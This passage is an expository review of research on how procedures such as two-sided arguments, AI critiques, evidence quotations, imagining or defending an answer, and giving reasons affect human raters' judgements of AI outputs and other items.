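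A majority vote would not have solved the problem. Averaged over both groups, people were right on only 38 per cent of the questions the model got wrong, so most votes on those questions would have gone to the model's mistaken answer.

### Checking an answer after seeing only one side

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, more money and access to the internet. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated their probabilities, read an answer and supporting explanation from GPT-4, and stated their probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a final verdict. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 per cent of the time.

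Half of them also received six research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. The questions didn't help overall, as people who had them were right 73 per cent of the time and people who didn't were right 74 per cent. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the questions did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when people earned an extra 15 dollars for each correct answer and could stop once they felt sure.

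Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, which left them further from the truth than before. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research had some value.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote participants in *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the paper. One participant, who had become more sure of a wrong medical answer, wrote, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." People treated a failure to find a contradiction as support, even in fields where they would have had trouble recognising one. The hindsight experiments had suggested this danger with unfamiliar topics, and here it appeared in people judging AI outputs.

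The model's research questions were part of the problem. Experts reviewed the questions accompanying GPT-4's wrong answers and thought only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 per cent. The model may have been unable to identify where people should look for its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Hard questions may also have misleading evidence online, which would raise confidence in wrong answers without any bias. Researchers could separate these explanations by having some people do their research before they see the model's answer. Ten people worked without AI help and were right 73 per cent of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of the ten did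 better than all 106 people in the main experiment and two did worse than almost all of the 106, so the group is too small and varied to settle the question.

Nobody in this study read an argument for the other answer, so it shows only how people check an answer after reading one side. It did not test whether reading the other side would have changed what they searched for.

### Arguments about things people already know

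Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people couldn't answer, but arguments can also shift verdicts on everyday questions. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions from two existing tests, one about social situations and one about general knowledge of the world. They used the official right answer to each question and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote a reason to find each answer plausible and a reason to find it implausible. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was a bedroom, and GPT-4o objected that people in many households share bedrooms.

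Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings from people who had read the reason for an answer, the reason against it, or both. Ratings ran from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how average ratings differed from those of people who had read no reasons.

| Reasons read | Right answer, social | Wrong answer, social | Right answer, general | Wrong answer, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
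| For the answer | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Reasons against an answer had the largest effect, lowering the average rating of right answers by more than a full point. Even reasons in favour of a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, readers infer that it is only plausible. However, the ratings without reasons came from an earlier study, so differences between the two sets of raters could also have contributed. When 17 language models rated the same answers, reasons in favour raised their average ratings of right answers.

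After reading reasons for both answers, people still rated right answers higher than wrong ones on average, but the gap narrowed from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on the social questions and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the general ones. So when raters can judge an item easily, giving them arguments for both answers may just add doubt where there was little reason for it. Each person in this experiment rated one answer at a time, and the effect might be smaller when people choose directly between two answers.

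A plain explanation can mislead AI judges about as much as one written to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a test in which 14 AI models decided whether to reject wrong answers. On average, the models rejected a wrong answer 12.7 percentage points less often when it came with a plain explanation, and 12.5 points less often when the explanation was written to persuade. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. No people took part, so the results can only suggest what to test in human raters.

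### Counterarguments on a question of opinion

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of the American public. Respondents first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again. They were forming an opinion about AI rather than judging an AI output.

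In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed below it. Of the 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it also called the argument fairly compelling. The pollsters then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same.

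The counterarguments may have reversed the direction in which people moved, and AI Impacts thinks they did. But the comparison is between separate rounds, the first of which was very small, and AI Impacts calls the whole poll "small and scrappy". The answers also seemed unstable in other ways. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and people found it more compelling than most of the real ones. People also gave much lower estimates when they answered with buttons, which included options for below 1 per cent and for 1 to 5 per cent, than when they typed a number or used a slider. The answers look like constructed preferences, and we can't tell from either round which estimates were closer to the truth.

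### Giving raters critiques or evidence

A developer can also show raters a critique of one answer without arguing for the other. Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models could critique their own answers to assist human evaluators. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that writes such critiques. According to the summary in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. If the critic is the better judge, a person who overrules it may add mistakes.

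Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore looked for cases where people could still improve accuracy. They used 1,918 sentences that careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate, taken from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker agreed with those marks 87.7 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of ordinary raters agreed 80.6 per cent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, however, the ordinary raters agreed more often, at 71.3 per cent against 60.5 per cent. Using their verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

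Raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's work on the difficult sentences. The fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict and a confidence level. Seeing its explanation, verdict and confidence led raters to over-rely on it. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent.

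This agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that people judged claims more accurately with Wikipedia passages than with an explanation when the explanation was wrong. Quotations give raters something to check without telling them what to conclude, as an argument does. The supplier can still influence raters by choosing which quotations to show. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5 per cent of the claims.

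The benefit may also be temporary. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping them, and the aids that pointed towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who tests an aid on new raters would need to test it again once those raters have experience.

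## Imagining, explaining or arguing for a position

Developers could also ask raters to adopt a position temporarily instead of looking for objections to it. A rater might imagine that an answer is correct, explain why it would be, defend it as an advocate would, or predict how someone else would judge it. The rater learns no new facts about the answer from these tasks, yet people tend to move towards a position they have adopted, even when a researcher picked it at random.

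The people in these experiments judged elections, firefighters, lawsuits and debating motions, not AI outputs. In the closest tests on AI outputs, such as Recchia and colleagues', people read a model's arguments but were not asked to imagine or defend an answer themselves.

### Imagining an election result

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter win as more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict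 a better season record.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. He concluded that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, and that imagining an event once makes it easier to picture again.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by Koehler, argues that people imagine or explain something by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how well it fits the evidence. Doing this changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, and leads them to neglect the alternatives. They become more confident because the evidence fits, even though it might fit another possibility just as well.

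Hirt and Markman found signs of this neglect in the reasons that students in their firefighter study wrote for their judgements. Students who had explained one of the three possibilities mentioned an average of 1.29 of them, compared with 1.55 for those who had explained nothing and 1.58 for those who had explained two.

If Koehler is right, any task that has people treat a claim as true can make them more confident in it. Rating forms sometimes separate accuracy from style by asking how clear an answer would be if its facts were right. A rater who answers that question first might rate the answer's accuracy too highly. This would be easy to test by changing the order of the questions.

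### Explanations that outlast their evidence

In 1977, Ross, Lepper and two colleagues gave people the case histories of real psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide or donate to the Peace Corps. According to Hirt and Markman, people thought the patient more likely to do what they had explained, even though they knew the event was hypothetical.

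In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) studied what happens when people explain a belief and then learn that the evidence for it was invented. Stanford students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. In half the students' versions, the successful firefighter had made riskier choices on a written test, and in the other half's he had made more cautious ones. In the second of two experiments, some students wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers then told them that both firefighters were fictitious, that chance had decided which version they read, and that the researchers did not know the true relationship between risk-taking and success. Other students got the same correction without having written an explanation, and the rest got no correction.

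All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new test questions. The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points.

| | Read that risk-takers did better | Read that cautious people did better | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, no explanation | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
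| Correction after writing an explanation | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Correction, no explanation | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

If the correction had worked completely, the gap would have been close to zero. The gap fell by more than half among students who hadn't written an explanation, but by only about a sixth among those who had. Each group had only ten students, so these estimates are rough, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant.

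The students seem to have understood and believed the correction. They could describe it accurately afterwards, and none voiced suspicion of it. But they still thought the pattern they had read about was true in real life. One student who had read that risk-takers did better warned the researchers that the experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of the opposite.

The content of the explanation may matter. In the first experiment, with 70 students, every student who read the cases had to write an explanation. Some gave a general cause, such as that firefighters must brave danger to save people, while others only restated what the two men had chosen. Students who gave a general cause kept more of their belief after the correction, presumably because that cause didn't depend on the two men being real. The second experiment showed a weaker pattern in the same direction, which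 could have been due to chance.

Anderson and colleagues don't claim that keeping a belief after losing the evidence for it is always irrational. A fictitious case can remind someone of a real reason. But the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs about the same job, and they can't both have been right. Hirt and Markman cite later work by Anderson in which the increased confidence lasted for at least a week.

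These results are consistent with Carroll's finding that explaining added nothing to imagining. Carroll's students considered only a hypothetical event, and he discredited nothing before asking for their predictions. In the firefighter study, an explanation gave students something to rely on after the evidence was discredited.

Raters could face a similar situation in training. Suppose a developer shows new raters two sample comparisons in which the longer answer wins and asks them to explain why, and they write that longer answers are more thorough. If the developer later withdraws the samples as mistakes, the raters may still prefer longer answers, and they would share this error because they all saw the same samples. Raters who know little about a subject may be more vulnerable. Among the baseball fans who explained only why the Expos might win, those with lower scores on a baseball quiz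 overestimated the Expos' chances more (a correlation of −0.41).

### A rater who imagines that answer A is correct

Suppose a user asks a model whether a freelancer has to register for sales tax. Answer A says yes, answer B says no, and each cites a numbered regulation. The rater knows nothing about sales tax, so at first both answers seem equally likely to be correct. The developer asks the rater to imagine that A is correct and then compare A with B.

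Bayes' rule gives the way a piece of evidence should change the odds:

odds on A after = odds on A before × P(evidence if A is correct) / P(evidence if B is correct)

For example, the evidence might be that A cites a regulation. A correct answer would probably do so, so the rater puts the top probability at 0.8. If the model cites regulations just as often when it is wrong, the bottom probability is also 0.8. The ratio is then 1, so the rater should stay at 50 per cent.

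However, a rater who is imagining that A is correct has no reason to work out the ratio's denominator. If the rater assumes a middling value of 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and the rater's belief in A rises to 62 per cent. B's citation deserves the same weight, but the rater hasn't imagined that B is correct and so doesn't count it. This biases the rater towards A, but the bias would have favoured B if the instruction had named B instead.

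Suppose the rater also imagines that B is correct and makes the same mistake about B's citation. This divides the odds on A by 1.6, which returns them to 1, or a probability of 50 per cent. The two errors cancel, although the rater has learned nothing about sales tax.

The two ratios cancel exactly only if the rater puts equal effort into imagining both answers. A tired rater might imagine B less fully and give its citation a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.6. The odds on A would then be 1.6/1.3, or about 1.23, and belief in A would stay at 55 per cent. The order effect would instead favour B if the answer imagined most recently came to mind more easily.

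Hirt and Markman tested for order effects in their firefighter and football studies and found none. On the 13-point firefighter scale, students who explained why risk-takers would succeed and then why they would fail gave an average rating of 8.7. Those who explained them in the reverse order averaged 8.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The students wrote one explanation straight after the other, so the order might matter more if a rater took a break in between. Hirt and Markman mention a 1982 experiment in which Anderson also reduced bias by having people explain both possibilities before they saw any evidence. A developer could similarly ask raters to imagine a yes and a no before showing them the answers.

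Imagining both answers may also fail when one sounds far-fetched, as a Marlins win did to the baseball fans. This is harmless if the far-fetched answer is wrong, but a correct answer about tax can sound odd to someone who doesn't know the rules.

Randomizing which answer the rater imagines first is an easy precaution. Any order effect then favours A for some raters and B for others, so it adds random noise instead of systematic error. If a developer always asked raters to imagine the newest model's answer first, every label could be biased in the same direction.

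### Learning a side before reading the case

Arguing for a position takes more commitment than imagining it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, cite experiments going back to Janis and King in 1954 in which people argued for a side that researchers had assigned at random and tended to move towards it. Schwardmann and colleagues call this self-persuasion. In a 1959 experiment, people told others that a boring task was enjoyable. Those paid 1 dollar to do so later rated the task 1.8 points higher than a control group did, on a scale from −5 to 5, while those paid 20 dollars rated it only 0.4 points higher. In a 2017 experiment, people who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves.

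People who argue for a side may become biased because they want to win, or because they read the evidence with their side in mind. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, separates these explanations. It used the same kind of lawsuit as the later study in which litigants listed their own weaknesses. Some participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the case materials, and others learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same reasons to want a good settlement, but only the first group could read the materials with their side in mind.

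Opponents who knew their role before reading disagreed more about what a fair settlement would be and what the judge would award, and they were less likely to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and also found a drop in settlements, but a substantially smaller one. The table gives Schwardmann and colleagues' estimates of how much learning the role early widened the disagreement. The estimates are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

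| Disagreement about | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| A fair settlement | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| The judge's award | 0.93 | 0.39 |

The replication is probably the better guide, because the original estimate looks too high. Schwardmann and colleagues put the original increase in disagreement about the judge's award at $25,491. In the later lawsuit study, where everyone knew their role, the whole gap between opponents was $21,783.

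Lawyers show a similar bias even with no personal claim at stake. Stark and Milyavsky summarize research in which lawyers and law students became overconfident and judged fairness in a self-serving way when they represented a client.

A protocol that asks raters to defend an answer should therefore let them read both answers before it assigns a side. This may not remove the bias, because raters still have to come up with arguments afterwards. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by arguing that it can help the client succeed. When she later has to report on whether the client's business will survive, those arguments come to mind easily and may make her too optimistic. Similarly, a rater who has just defended answer A would easily recall the arguments for it when choosing between A and B, which may bias the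 choice.

### Debaters who come to believe their case

Most people in the laboratory experiments had little practice at arguing. Schwardmann and colleagues studied people who debate regularly, at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had more than two years of experience on average. In each round, organizers randomly assigned teams to argue for or against a motion, such as one expressing regret about the EU's freedom of movement. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up.

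Just before and just after each debate, the debaters stated how likely it was that certain factual statements helpful to one side were true. They also estimated the chance that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, so that their own skill would not affect the answer. They could win money for accurate answers to both questions. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that supported a side of the motion, choosing from nine possible splits.

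The table shows how much more the debaters arguing for the motion favoured it than those arguing against it.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Expected chance of wins in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation to a charity on the motion's side | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

All the differences were statistically significant except the donation gap before the debate. After the debate, the researchers asked about other rooms only at the two online competitions. The gap there had been 6.9 points before the debate, so it grew less than the table suggests.

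Fifteen minutes of preparation therefore changed what people believed about facts. The effects on factual beliefs and expected wins were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked especially divisive topics, and that journals may have favoured large effects. The effect also varied by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

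An hour of debate didn't significantly reduce any of these gaps, even though the debaters were listening. At the online competitions, they could name an average of 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it. The debate did seem to reduce disagreement along political lines. Debaters whose politics matched the motion gave the facts that helped it 4.6 points more credence than other debaters did before the debate, and 1.4 points more afterwards. Many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debate didn't reinforce their political leanings the way it reinforced their assigned side. Hearing both sides may do less for a rater who has to defend one of them than for a rater who only listens.

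Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but no less bias in their expectations about other rooms. At the end of the online competitions, after at least one more debate on another topic, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80 per cent of its size straight after the debate.

The debaters were also less accurate than the adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side. Each person's chance of winning the prize was one minus the squared error of their stated probability, so one minus the average chance of winning is a Brier score, where lower is better. The score was about 0.35 for the debaters and 0.307 for the adjudicators. Always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, so the questions were hard and both groups were overconfident. Adjudicators were not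 chosen at random and tend to be experienced debaters, so some of the difference may come from skill rather than from having a side.

If a developer had half the raters defend answer A and half defend answer B, the effects on their judgements would tend to cancel out in the average, but the raters would disagree more. If every rater defended the answer they already preferred, as people often do when explaining a choice, they could become more confident in their first impressions. A person who plays a debater in an AI debate trial should not judge the same question afterwards, even a day later.

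### Predicting someone else's verdict

Raters are rarely representative of the people who will use a model, so a developer may want to know how others would judge an answer. A perspective-taking instruction asks the rater to imagine how someone else would see the answer, such as a patient reading about their own diagnosis, and then judge it. A predicted label records what the rater expects another group to decide. Content moderation researchers use predicted labels to study "vicarious offence", asking people whether an online comment offends them and whether they think it would offend people with different politics.

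Asking raters to take someone else's perspective measures something different from asking them to predict another group's labels. A rater who takes a patient's perspective still gives a personal verdict, and there may be no correct answer to compare it with. A predicted label can be checked even when the question is a matter of taste, because the developer can ask the other group. If a rater predicts that 70 per cent of nurses would prefer answer A and only 45 per cent do, the prediction is off by 25 percentage points.

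The debating competitions give some idea of how accurate such predictions can be. At the online events, Schwardmann and colleagues asked adjudicators to predict the average answers of the debaters on each side, with a prize of up to 15 euros for accuracy. The adjudicators were familiar with competitive debating and predicted most of the average effects well. They expected a gap between the sides of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, where the true gap was 7.8, and of 7.7 points in expected wins, where the true gap was 7.2. They also expected debaters to give more to charities on their own side, but the debaters at these events did not.

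Adjudicators were less accurate at predicting which questions would divide the debaters most. Across 30 factual questions, the correlation between the predicted and actual gaps was 0.34, so the predictions accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation. The actual gaps were estimated from limited numbers of debaters, so the true correlation was probably somewhat higher. Still, a reward model learns from labels on individual items, and raters who know a group's general leanings may not know how it would judge a particular pair of answers.

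Predictions can also reflect the predictor's own bias. In a 1993 lawsuit experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues include in their comparison, people arguing opposite sides differed by $17,710 on what would be fair, and their predictions of what a judge would award still differed by $14,527. Debaters similarly thought that adjudicators in other rooms would favour the side they were arguing. Asking people what others would decide, instead of what they think themselves, may therefore remove only a little of the bias.

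The wording of the request could also create a bias. Asking a rater to imagine how a religious reader would object to an answer presupposes that the reader would object. Carroll's students rated an election result as more likely after imagining it, and a rater who imagines an objection may similarly overestimate how many religious readers would make it. A more neutral request would ask the rater to imagine one religious reader who objects and one who doesn't, and then estimate the share who would object. The developer could ask a sample of religious readers the same question and use their answers to correct the predictions, or to decide whether the predictions are accurate enough to use.

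## Stating a first answer, giving reasons and taking more time

Researchers ask for a first answer to measure how much raters later change it. Developers ask for reasons to catch careless raters, or allow more time in the hope of better work. These steps may also affect what raters decide, though that isn't their main purpose. Most of the evidence comes from people judging political issues, jams, paintings and web pages, not AI outputs.

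### Standing by a first answer

A rater might give answer A a 70 per cent chance of being right, read two arguments and then state a second probability. The first number can keep the second close to it through commitment or anchoring. Commitment is the tendency to defend a position after stating it. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little, which is how Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the high prices people put on long-shot bets. Commitment should weaken when nobody else will see the first answer, but anchoring should still occur.

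Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and others rated the policies first. Some knew their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their views to another participant, whose own views were liberal, conservative or unknown.

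The researchers then scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. Someone who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't understand why anyone disagreed scored 1. Someone who weighed disgust at some crimes against the fear of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Had to justify views to | Thoughts written before stating a view | Thoughts written after stating a view |
|---|---|---|
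| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown opinions | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had stated a view and expected to defend it thought in simpler terms than people who had stated one anonymously. Stating a view anonymously did not simplify people's thinking. These results fit commitment better than anchoring as an explanation, although stating a view anonymously did have some effect. Most participants were liberal, and those in the anonymous group listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue after stating their views, compared with 1.75 before.

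Answering early also had an advantage, because people who wrote down their thoughts before rating policies moved their stated views towards those of their audience. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, their ratings averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one. People who rated the policies straight away averaged 4.71 and 4.67. Both groups knew who the listener would be, so the extra thinking seems to have gone partly into imagining what that person would want to hear.

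Participants in this experiment stated each view only once, so the experiment shows how people think after taking a position but doesn't measure how readily they abandon it when they see new evidence.

### What before-and-after designs measure

Many experiments on judgement collect a verdict before and after a step in the procedure. Recchia and colleagues did this with people judging model answers, AI Impacts did it in its poll, and some debate studies record what judges believed beforehand. The design is efficient because each person serves as their own comparison. But it measures the step's effect on people who have already given an answer, which most raters in ordinary labelling work have not done.

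Stating a first answer could make people change their minds either less or more. Commitment and anchoring would make them change less, but being asked the same question twice may suggest that the researcher expects a new answer.

In the earlier invented example, writing a counterargument first cuts the number of raters who prefer answer A from 70 in 100 to 55. If the number falls only from 70 to 62 among raters who also record a first choice, the procedure effect is 8 percentage points instead of 15. A developer who relied on the before-and-after figure would then underestimate the step's effect by about half.

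An experiment can measure how asking for a first answer changes a procedure's effect by randomly assigning people to give a first answer, follow the procedure, do both or do neither. The change is the procedure's effect among people who answered first minus its effect among those who did not, here 8 − 15 = −7 points. Tetlock and colleagues used a similar design, varying whether people stated a view before or after thinking, but they didn't measure changes of view. A simpler precaution is to ask only a random fifth of participants for a first answer and check whether their final verdicts differ from everyone else's.

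Recchia and colleagues asked both groups for initial probabilities, so giving a first answer can't by itself explain why people who read arguments for both sides moved less towards the model's answer. But it could have made the gap between the groups larger or smaller than it would be among ordinary raters.

### Expecting to justify a verdict

In this research, accountability means expecting to justify one's judgement to somebody, and its effect depends a good deal on when people learn that they will have to. In 1983, Tetlock gave people evidence about a murder trial. Those who expected to justify their verdict remembered the evidence better and, unlike the others, did not give extra weight to what they had read first. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his research, this benefit appeared only when people knew they would have to justify their verdict before they saw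 the evidence.

In another of Tetlock's experiments from 1983, people who knew their listener's politics shifted their stated views towards the listener's and thought no more carefully than usual. Those who didn't know the listener's politics kept their views but thought in more complex ways, apparently because they were preparing for objections from any direction. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock calls some of these changes "elastic-band shifts", because people revert once the audience has gone.

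This is a reason for developers to tell raters that their work will be reviewed before they read the answers, but not to tell them what the reviewer likes. If raters know that the reviewer prefers short answers, their labels may reflect the reviewer's taste. If one reviewer checks everyone's work, all the raters will be biased in the same direction, which makes the error systematic.

Accountability can also do harm when people don't know what their audience wants. According to a chapter from the National Academies, accountable people calibrate their probabilities better and pay more attention to evidence against their hypotheses. The chapter also cites studies in which they put more into failing projects, fell for plausible but faulty reasoning and were distracted by nearly irrelevant details. Such distraction could be a problem with AI answers, which often contain many details of this kind.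 A rater who expects to be questioned might give weight to a regulation number simply because it is easy to mention when defending the rating.

### Reasons and matters of taste

Having to give a reason can change a preference even when nobody will challenge it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed with the experts less than the other students did. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that there were five jams and that the other students wrote reasons for their choice of university subject instead. The other students' ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for the students who analysed the jams.

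In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups made choices further from expert opinion than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that looking for reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes pushes judgements towards the middle and makes the options look alike. The second problem could affect developers who have raters score each answer for accuracy, tone, clarity and several other qualities before choosing one.

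There are several reasons to be cautious about the jam results. According to the MIT Press Reader, most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been relying on fading memories. In an early version of the study, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more, but five people are too few to show much. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written. Expert opinion is an odd standard for liking, since a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake.

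Later satisfaction is a fairer test. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, describe an experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) in which people chose an art poster to take home. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, people who had listed reasons for liking or disliking the posters were less happy with their choice than those who had not. Wilson and colleagues accept that examining a preference can improve it, but they claim that people often form satisfactory preferences without doing so, and that searching for reasons can disrupt those preferences.

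Nordgren and Dijksterhuis tested whether people who look for reasons reach the same answer each time. In separate experiments, 32 students rated Chinese characters, 73 rated paintings and 60 rated jellybeans, all twice within an hour. Those told to think hard and find clear reasons were less consistent than those told to trust their first impression. For the characters, their two ratings differed by an average of 7.9 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.8 for the first-impression group. The jellybean experiment also had a group with no instructions, which was about as consistent as the first-impression group, so thinking hard reduced consistency. Thinking hard also did not make people better at telling paintings in the Museum of Modern Art from paintings in the Museum of Bad Art.

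These results are fragile, because the differences for characters and paintings only just reached statistical significance. "Thinking hard" about a character took 4.6 seconds on average instead of 2.4, so the results are weak evidence about a rater who compares two long answers for ten minutes.

If giving reasons does have these effects on raters, collecting more labels would average out the inconsistency but not a shift towards qualities that are easy to put into words. Someone comparing two condolence letters may prefer the warmer one without being able to say what makes it warm. If asked for a reason, the rater may notice that the other letter is more detailed, write that down and then choose that letter. Other raters are likely to think of the same reason, so their labels would share the error.

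### Reasons that a rater can point to

Web-search companies pay people to judge whether a page is relevant to a search, a task much closer to labelling AI answers. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had online workers judge 700 pages in this way, with five workers per page. In one version of the task, workers gave only a verdict, while in the other they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. The researchers compared the verdicts with existing judgements by trained assessors.

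| | Verdict only | Verdict and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

McDonnell and colleagues ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the gain came from requiring workers to supply them. Finding an excerpt makes a worker look at the page, and inventing a plausible one takes about as much effort as doing the job. The workers may also have expected someone to check. If so, they knew in advance that the excerpt would make them accountable to an audience whose opinion they didn't know.

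Some of the gain could come from a difference in which workers completed the task. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, point out that both versions paid five cents a page, so workers who expected the excerpts to take longer may have avoided the task, given up or rushed. If careless workers left, a developer with a fixed team of raters would see a smaller improvement. Workers' experience does not seem to explain the result. In the part of the data the researchers still had, accuracy was higher with excerpts both for workers who had done at least 20 tasks (78.5 against 63 per cent) and for those who had done fewer (74.7 against 61.5 per cent).

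Using the excerpts to filter judgements was less dependable. When McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgements whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts, accuracy with five workers rose from 92 to 96 per cent. But *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), which collected roughly 25,000 further judgements, found that such filtering reduced accuracy.

The most likely explanation for the opposite results seems to be that workers could use an excerpt to check relevance against the page, while the students had no such criterion for jam and had to put a taste into words. However, the experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied this factor alone. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis did find that the harm from deliberating depended on how complex the information was, which suggests that giving reasons does less damage when there is little to weigh up.

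A developer could therefore ask raters to quote the sentence that contains a factual error, or to give an input on which a piece of code fails. An open "explain your choice" box has less support. Kutlu and colleagues chose excerpts partly because free text brings in many responses that are hard to check and often aren't reasons. But asking for excerpts can also distort the comparison if raters can quote only one kind of fault. They can't quote an omission, for example, and in the web-page task about a tenth of the responses were a fixed phrase that workers typed when the text offered no support for their verdict.

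### What more time buys

Extra time helps only if raters use it to find something out. The trivia players who spent about three minutes listing reasons didn't become significantly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question and did no better than GPT-4 alone. By contrast, workers who had to find an excerpt took only about two seconds longer, and their accuracy rose by 15 percentage points.

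A bolder claim was that deliberation makes complex choices worse. In an early experiment, 60 per cent of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after a few minutes of solving anagrams, compared with 25 per cent of those who spent the time thinking about the cars. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* lists several failed attempts to replicate this kind of result. The MIT Press Reader describes a later test with almost 400 people, in which about 60 per cent chose the best option regardless of how they decided or how long they had. People in these experiments had to rely on their memory of the options, so extra time gave them nothing new to examine, whereas a rater with both answers on the screen can go back and check them.

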